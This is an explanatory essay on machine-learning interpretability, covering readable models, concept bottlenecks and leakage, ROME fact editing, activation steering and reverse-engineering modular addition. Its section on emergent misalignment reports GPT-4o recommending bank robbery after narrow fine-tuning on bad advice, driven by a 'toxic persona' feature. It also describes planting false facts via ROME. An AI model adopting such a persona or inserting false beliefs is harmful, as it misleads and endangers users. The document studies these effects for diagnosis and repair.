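Rudin describes a typical explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates a black box. If the second model always matched the black box, the two would be equivalent, and people could use the simpler one instead. So an explanation that is really simpler has to be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of decisions, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and readers can't tell which ones.

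An explanation can also match a model's decisions without showing how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS never uses race.

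Rudin's argument works best against explanations that claim to stand in for a whole model. The statement "h2 is positive for high income inside the district" describes only one neuron in the loan network, but it is exactly right. Rudin also objects that partial explanations can leave out what matters. She shows two attention maps of the same photograph that look essentially the same, although one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute".

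### Where accuracy need not suffer

Many people accept black boxes because they expect a readable model to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, particularly for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past arrests. COMPAS needs more than 130 such facts about a person. An algorithm called CORELS found a much shorter model in data from Broward County, Florida:

```
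if age is 18–20 and sex is male                → predict arrest within two years
else if age is 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences    → predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences             → predict arrest
else                                           → predict no arrest
```

Its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS. It is also less affected by clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

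Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching its performance is weak evidence about what a neural network could do. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning predicted rearrest about as well as readable models did. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. She reports that readable models performed just as well as black boxes, and her own team won a prize with one.

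She also offers a reason to expect this. A finite dataset often allows many models with close to the best possible accuracy, and she calls this set of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Finding that model can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge, and a company that sells predictions has little reason to look for it. Rudin therefore suggests a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists.

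Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and nearly all of it concerns tabular data. A pixel or a word fragment has little meaning by itself, so a model of images or text has to build its own features. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. But she cites prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples and were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. This is encouraging for image classification, but a language model has to do far more than choose between known classes.

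### Deleting a condition from the loan rule

The loan network is a good case for Rudin, since its three inputs already have plain meanings. The bank could replace it with a rule:

```
approve if income = 1 and debt = 0 and postcode = 0
```

Anyone can see the bias here. Deleting the last condition removes it and changes the decisions in the same way as setting the weight of −4 to 0.

Deleting the postcode condition only helps if the bank uses the rule to make its decisions. If it keeps using the network and files the rule as documentation, only the documentation changes. A readable model can also be biased. CORELS would learn the postcode condition too if somebody trained it on the bank's past decisions, although people could then see the condition and object. In a longer rule, they might delete the postcode and overlook another condition, such as the applicant's school, that has nearly the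 same effect.

### What a distilled rule leaves out

Larger networks usually don't translate into a rule as exactly as the loan network does. People can instead distil a network by training a smaller "student" model on its predictions, as *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. The student might be a decision tree, whose branches people can follow, or a graph with concepts as nodes and their effects as arrows.

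A readable student has to be small, and keeping it small can remove exactly what an auditor is looking for. CORELS and similar algorithms choose the model that minimises

```
share of cases misclassified + λ · size of the model
```

In distillation, a case counts as misclassified if the student's output differs from the network's. Suppose we measure size by the number of conditions, set λ to 0.03, and 2% of applicants in the records are like (1,0,1). The full rule scores 0 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.09. Without the postcode condition, the score is 0.02 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.08, so the algorithm picks the shorter rule. This student matches the network on 98% of applicants but doesn't reveal the bias, and the network still refuses the other 2%.

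How much this gap matters depends on what the bank does with the student. If the student replaces the network, the bank should judge it by its own accuracy and fairness, and the disagreement is an improvement. If the network stays in use, the bank most needs to know where the two disagree, which an average agreement rate hides. Räuker and colleagues cite a method that trains the network to behave like a decision tree, which should leave less for a distilled tree to miss.

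### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then compute the answer from them, extend the idea of readable inputs to images. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how to turn an ordinary network into one. They resize a layer so that it has one neuron per concept, which divides the network into a part g that ends at this layer and a part f that follows it. They then train both parts on examples that people have labelled with the answer y and the true concepts c:

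```
ĉ = g(x)          predicted concepts
ŷ = f(ĉ)          predicted answer
minimise   error(ŷ, y) + w · error(ĉ, c)
```

In joint training, the weight w sets how much the concepts matter compared with the answer. In sequential training, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and on identifying 200 species of bird, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

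| Model | X-rays: root mean square error on a 0–3 scale | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The x-ray task suits the method especially well, because radiologists use the same concepts when they assign the grade.

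The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept. If the model mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a radiologist can change that value and f will recompute the grade. In a simulation that took the correct values from the dataset, fixing two concepts reduced the x-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Replacing the concepts with their true values slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with a very low w, because its "concepts" no longer represented the features they were named after.

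Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to find the same concepts inside standard networks. The probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. When people know in advance which concepts matter, training a network to use them can work better than looking for them afterwards, but somebody has to label the concepts in the training data.

### Concept leakage

A concept neuron usually outputs a probability, which can carry more information than the neuron's label suggests. Suppose the bank trains a bottleneck with a single concept, "high income without heavy debt". The network gives it a probability of 0.95 for (1,0,0), 0.75 for (1,0,1) and less than 0.5 for everyone else. Every prediction is correct when rounded to yes or no. But if f approves only applicants above 0.9, the model still applies the postcode rule, even though the concept's label doesn't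 include postcode. A loan officer who raised the 0.75 to 1 would reverse the refusal, even though the rounded prediction about the applicant's finances was already correct.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took a set of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so the correct labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, which saw only the two predicted probabilities, told odd from even with 69% accuracy, when it should have managed only 50%.

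The first network was not trained to hide extra information in its probabilities, because its training ended before the second network learned to tell odd digits from even ones. The probabilities still varied with how far each image was from the first network's boundary for a 4 or a 5, so they contained some information about which digit the image showed.

Joint training can cause much more leakage. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model given only the true values of the two concepts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept neurons must also have carried information about the third quantity.

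*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors can assess from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts cover. Training therefore rewards the model for encoding signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change the information about spread too.

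One remedy for leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that these hard bottlenecks leak little, but they start with much lower accuracy and improve slowly when people correct only a few concepts. Another remedy is to give the model an open bypass for information that the concepts lack, but then the concepts no longer explain the whole answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that closing these bypasses can substantially reduce accuracy.

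Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal leakage, since leakage usually improves accuracy. Researchers have therefore developed leakage scores, which compare how much the predicted concepts and the true concepts reveal about the answer. A low score can still be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM scored 0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck, because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

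### Programs with learned parts

A third approach is to write an explicit program and use neural networks only for the steps that nobody can write by hand. For a bank that receives application letters, it might look like this:

```
income = read_income(letter)      learned
debt   = read_debt(letter)        learned
approve if income = 1 and debt = 0
```

The decision rule is readable and contains no postcode, but the bias could return through a learned part. Suppose `read_income` recognises a high income in 95% of letters from outside the district but only 80% of letters from inside it. Among debt-free applicants with high incomes, the program would refuse those from the district four times as often as those from outside it. An auditor can still test `read_income` separately, because the program specifies what it should output.

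Language models can now write such programs. The model proposes a program, software runs it on test cases, and the model revises it until it passes. People can read the finished program even if they don't understand the model that wrote it, provided the program doesn't call the model again to make the difficult judgements. This approach suits a lending policy better than open-ended conversation, which would depend almost entirely on the learned parts.

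### Language models with named concepts

Researchers have also built concept bottlenecks into language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model in which raising the activation of a "sport" neuron should make the model write about sport. An extra adversarial training step made this control much better than the near-random results without it, so naming a neuron after a concept during training does not guarantee that the neuron controls that concept.

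The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so they built software that extracted tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 named concepts. A second model then labelled the training text with them. Just before Steerling predicts a token, it splits its final activations into three parts:

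```
h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual
```

The known concepts have names, the model learned the unknown ones without labels, and the residual is what is left over. The model's last step is linear, so the score of every possible token is the sum of one contribution each from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. A user can steer the model by strengthening or weakening a concept's direction.

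Madsen and colleagues stress that this breakdown is exact, but that follows from defining the residual as the remainder, and a breakdown into meaningless directions would be exact too. The share of each score that comes from named concepts matters more. They report that concepts supply 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure combines known concepts, which have names, with unknown ones. If a token's score consisted of 0.5 from known concepts, 1.2 from unknown ones and 0.3 from the residual, the measure would be 85%, even though known concepts supplied only 25%. The split also comes after an ordinary transformer has done most of the computation, so it doesn't explain how the model arrived at its concepts.

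Leakage is a problem here as well. Madsen and colleagues often replace the predicted concepts with the true ones during training, to keep other information out of the predictions. They also penalise linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, which helps keep their contributions separate. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that uncorrelated concepts can still contain information about each other.

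On average, Steerling's benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate how much the bottleneck reduces performance. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the bottleneck, and concluded that the reduction is small and does not grow with scale. The result is promising, but it comes from the developer, and the fitted curves leave wide uncertainty about very large models.

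### Readable circuits without chosen concepts

Weight-sparse transformers can be built without a list of concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small ones on Python code. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and after training, researchers work out what it does. The models contain no explicit symbols or rules, so this is an inner method, not a neurosymbolic one.

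Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could without losing good performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall training loss.

The quotation circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The models still did the tasks when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside such circuits, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuits.

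The description of a second circuit passed a harder test by predicting a failure on inputs that nobody had tried. This circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with one bracket where it needed two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights seem to have a meaning individually, far more than in ordinary models.

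These results come from small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues chose tasks that looked simple and worked out only three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

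## Whether looking inside helps people edit a model

By translating a change in a sparse model into an ordinary one, Gao and colleagues edited the ordinary model's behaviour from the inside. The case for edits of this kind combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. A network's internals offer places where a small change alters one behaviour and leaves the rest alone.
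2. Understanding the network tells people where those places are.
3. Edits made there work better than prompting the model or training it further.

In the loan network, setting the weight of −4 to 0 changes one decision of eight, the wrongful refusal of (1,0,1). But this is not the only edit that works. The network's formulas contain eight numbers, and changing any one of five of them is enough:

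| Number changed | From | To | Decision on (1,0,1) | Other decisions that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of h2 in the score | −4 | 0 | approve | none |
| Weight of postcode in h2 | 1 | 0 | approve | none |
| Weight of income in h2 | 1 | 0 | approve | none |
| Constant in h2 | −1.5 | −2 | approve | none |
| Weight of h1 in the score | 1 | 5 | approve | none |
| Weight of income in h1 | 1 | 3 | approve | (1,1,0) |
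| Constant in h1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | approve | five applicants |
| Weight of debt in h1 | −1 | any value | refuse | depends on the value |

Someone who understood the network would choose one of the first four edits, which all disable h2 or cut it off from the score. Raising the weight of h1 to 5 leaves the postcode rule in place but makes sound finances outweigh it. The applicant then scores 0.5, while someone with the same finances outside the district scores 2.5. If the bank later required a score above 1, it would refuse her again. So a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited part was at fault, and this matters for language models too.

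### How ROME rewrites a fact

The best-known attempt to find and edit a fact inside a language model is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

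1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" as these enter the network. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put one recorded activation back, at one token and one layer.

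The effect of that activation is the amount of probability it recovers:

```
effect = P("Seattle", corrupted, one activation restored) − P("Seattle", corrupted)
```

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Activations just before the prediction had a strong effect, as expected. More surprisingly, so did activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers, whose outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

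Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that these MLP layers work as a memory. An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns the incoming activations into a vector k, and the second, W, turns k into the output v = Wk. They interpret k as a key that identifies the subject and v as a value that encodes what the model has learned about it.

Moving the Space Needle to Paris then takes three steps. The first is to find its key, k\*, by putting 50 short random texts in front of the name and averaging the vectors k at its last token. The second is to find a new value, v\*. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output, without much changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The third step changes W so that the key produces the new value:

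```
minimise   ‖ŴK − V‖   subject to   Ŵk* = v*

solution:  Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ
           Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)
```

K and V contain the keys and values already in the memory. The matrix C = KKᵀ, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text, describes the directions that are most common among the existing keys. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, so the layer returns exactly the new value. The term C⁻¹ keeps the change small for common keys. The change is "rank-one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

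Understanding the network suggests which matrix to change in this edit and what form the change should take, but gradient descent still determines the value, much as in ordinary training.

### Success, generalisation and damage

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for an editor to insert. They checked whether the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, whether it still did so when they rephrased the prompt, and whether it left similar subjects alone. After the Space Needle moves to Paris, for example, other Seattle landmarks should stay where they are. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

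| Method | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a second network that predicts weight changes | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. This is good evidence that networks contain places where a small edit has a specific effect. It is weaker evidence against fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models were trained on only the new statement. A developer could also train on rephrasings and facts about similar subjects, which would address the two failures in the table. On an older benchmark with easier edits, ROME was only competitive with other methods.

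Some damage did not show up in these scores. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks. Edited models also generate false details that fit the new fact. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine.

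The update formula also shows why later edits could undo earlier ones. Suppose a layer takes keys of two numbers and outputs one number, W starts at (0, 0), and C is the identity matrix. An editor gives the key (1, 0) an output of 1, which makes W = (1, 0). A similar subject with the key (0.8, 0.6) now gets an output of 0.8, although nobody meant to change it. If the editor then sets that subject's output to −1, W becomes (−0.44, −1.08), and the output for the first key drops from 1 to −0.44, which undoes the first edit.

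How often this happens in a real model depends on how much the keys overlap. The small drop for similar subjects, from 78.1% to 75.4%, suggests that one edit usually does little harm, but it doesn't show what hundreds of edits would do. Meng and colleagues present ROME, which makes one edit at a time, as a tool for studying how models store facts. They developed a separate method, MEMIT, for making many edits at once.

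Edits of this kind are also detectable. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one pattern ROME leaves in a matrix can reveal the edited layer. That could help an auditor who suspects someone has planted false information.

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

ROME's edits worked best in roughly the layers where causal tracing found strong effects, which seemed to confirm the tracing results. Meng and colleagues based this comparison on averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work.

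They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of every layer, then applied ROME at nine different layers and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the greatest possible rise. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

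The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

There may have been little for tracing to predict with ROME, because its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so which fact was being edited could make little difference within most layers. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored rephrased prompts and similar subjects, and when they used a different model, dataset and tracing method. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and other editing methods, including fine-tuning. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

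Tracing was most useful on a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble it, in which they trained the model to give the right answer when noise hid the subject. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

One reading of these results is that localisation fails. Many researchers support a claim about where a network does something by editing that place and observing the expected change. If edits elsewhere work just as well, a successful edit is not strong evidence for the location. Tracing also locates a function only roughly, because researchers usually restore the outputs of several neighbouring layers together.

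Hase and colleagues prefer a different explanation. They suggest that tracing finds the activations that carry a fact while the model runs, which need not be where a change would best override it. In the loan network, for example, tracing the refusal of (1,0,1) leads to h2, yet raising the weight of h1 also reverses the decision. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so one layer may be able to override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

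Existing experiments do not show which reading is right, but either one gives reason to doubt that tracing a fact will show which layer to edit.

Tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to MLP layers and to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues studied only short factual prompts in English, on two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Räuker and colleagues cite a more favourable case, in which researchers estimated each neuron's importance with Shapley values and used the results to choose which neurons to remove or modify. These changes reduced bias or improved robustness.

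Some researchers now edit a model without first searching for the right layer. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests editing methods on moral judgements, does no causal tracing and applies ROME at the layer a software library sets by default.

### Steering changes activations instead of weights

Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

```
h ← h + α·w
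```

The vector w is a direction that should represent some concept, and α sets the strength. A simple way to find w is to average the activations for texts that contain the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. Researchers can also take w from a probe or a feature in a sparse autoencoder.

The loan network shows how steering can change decisions it wasn't meant to change. The refused applicant's h2 is 0.5, so adding −0.5 to it gives her the loan. But steering adds −0.5 to everyone's h2, which raises every score by 2. The bank would then also approve all four applicants with low incomes and one with heavy debt. Holding h2 at 0, which researchers call clamping, corrects the decision on her loan without changing the others.

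### AxBench compares steering with simply asking

A bank that uses a language model could do something much simpler than either method and tell the model to ignore the applicant's address. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *AxBench*. They tested whether different methods could make two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers.

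A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0. For example, an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0. For each steering method, the researchers chose the strength that scored best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also used AUC to measure how well most of the methods detected a concept in a text.

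| Method | How it steers | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning of small changes to activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning of small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
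| Sparse autoencoder | The direction of one feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | The direction that best detects the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best on average, followed by fine-tuning. Only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close to these two, and it fell well behind prompting on the larger model. For every steering method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

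The probe's direction was among the best for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model produce it. As with causal tracing, knowing where a model carries information was a poor guide to changing what it does.

AxBench may be unfair to steering. Developers train these models to follow prompts, so prompting has an advantage. The sparse autoencoders also depended on automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas, so a poor score could mean a feature had the wrong label.

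Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested the second possibility. They labelled features by matching them with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA but remained below prompting. This shows that bad labels explain part of the earlier failure. But their procedure kept only the features that best matched a tag, and the LoRA result came from AxBench's concepts, so they did not compare the two methods on the same task. Someone who wants to change a particular behaviour cannot choose whichever concept has a good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

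Other work from 2026 suggests that how well steering compares with prompting depends on how specific the change is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting beat steering overall. Steering matched or beat prompting for the broadest descriptions of a behaviour, but fell further behind as the descriptions became more detailed. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes to activations. Comparisons with fine-tuning are rarer. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompts.

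### Features that control a misaligned persona

Steering looks more useful when the behaviour is a broad trait. The best example comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For instance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

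To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after this training. They recorded the features' activations on 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one and selected the ten that most increased misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

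The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. These findings suggest why narrow training has such broad effects. The model learned to imitate unpleasant characters from its original training text, and strengthening such a character is an easy way to produce bad advice, but the character also behaves badly elsewhere.

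*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to their normal rate of such answers. These experiments need a control, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that researchers should also test random directions of matching size and number.

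Researchers found these features by looking inside the model, and editing them changes its general character. But Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary training to repair a GPT-4o that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code. Training it for 35 steps on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%. Neither method required knowing about the toxic persona. Some bad behaviours on a broader test did not disappear completely, and the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

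The feature was more useful for diagnosis. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the behavioural test still detected no misalignment. A developer could use that warning to clean the data before the problem appeared. Wang and colleagues caution that this was an easy case, because they already knew what behaviour to look for and compared two models separated by only a short period of training.

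### Which claims hold up

ROME and the persona features are good evidence that people can edit a network through its internals, but they only partly support the claim that understanding a network tells people where to edit it. Causal tracing narrowed the choice to a type of layer and a token, and comparing activations reduced 2.1 million features to 1,000, but in both cases the researchers still had to try edits to find out which ones worked.

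Most evidence so far suggests that these edits do not beat prompting or fine-tuning. ROME's advantage was over models trained on a single sentence, and steering usually loses to a well-written prompt. In GPT-4o, fine-tuning on about 120 ordinary examples repaired most of the damage.

AxBench measures whether a model will bring a topic into its answers. For safety, though, the most important comparison may be how well each kind of change survives a user who is trying to undo it, which AxBench does not test. A jailbreak can override a prompt, and further training can reverse fine-tuning. An edit at the source of a behaviour might last longer, as it did in the loan network, but this still needs testing in large models.

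## Whether a network's algorithm can be recovered from its parts

Researchers can edit a network without knowing how it works, as in ROME, where gradient descent finds the new value. Reverse engineering aims to go further and describe the procedure the network follows. Plausible procedures are easy to write down, so the description should meet three conditions. People must be able to follow it. It must correctly predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find it. It must also correctly predict how the network responds when someone changes a part the description names.

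The last condition matters because a table of inputs and outputs can't choose between two procedures that give the same answers. For example, the bank could replace its loan network with one that has a single neuron:

```
h     = ReLU(i − d − p − 0.5)
score = h
```

This network makes the same eight decisions as the original, so an auditor who sees only the decisions cannot tell the two networks apart. But with h2 switched off, the original approves applicant (1,0,1), whom it had refused, while the new network refuses everyone when its only neuron is switched off. The two would also differ on inputs outside the table. If the bank entered p = 0.5 for an applicant who spends half the year in the district, the original would approve her with a score of 0.5 and the new network would refuse her with a score of 0.

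Real networks also differ in this way, even on modular addition, the clock arithmetic that a small transformer learned to do with waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which networks learned different circuits for this task when researchers changed the networks' design or training settings.

### Addition by rotation

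In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

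According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating:

```
1. Look up      cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb),   where w = 2πk/113
2. Combine      cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
                sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. Score each   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
   answer c
4. Add up the scores for several values of k and choose the highest total
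```

For example, on a clock face with 12 numbers and k = 1, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and 0.5. Step 2 gives a cosine of (0.5 × −0.866) − (−0.866 × 0.5) = 0 and a sine of (−0.866 × −0.866) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1, which is the point at 90 degrees. In step 3, the answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1. The method therefore gets 10 + 5 = 3 without subtracting 12.

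With 113 numbers, one frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones. Whichever k the network used, the right answer would score 1 and two wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. They then found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer closely follow a formula built from a single frequency. The output weights read the neurons along ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. These patterns suggest which algorithm the network uses, and the interventions test whether it does use it. In the table, loss measures error, and random guessing would give a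 loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing everything the description leaves out slightly improves the network's performance, and removing what it includes makes the network perform worse than guessing. The formulas also cover the 70% of pairs that were not used in training. The description therefore meets all three conditions very well.

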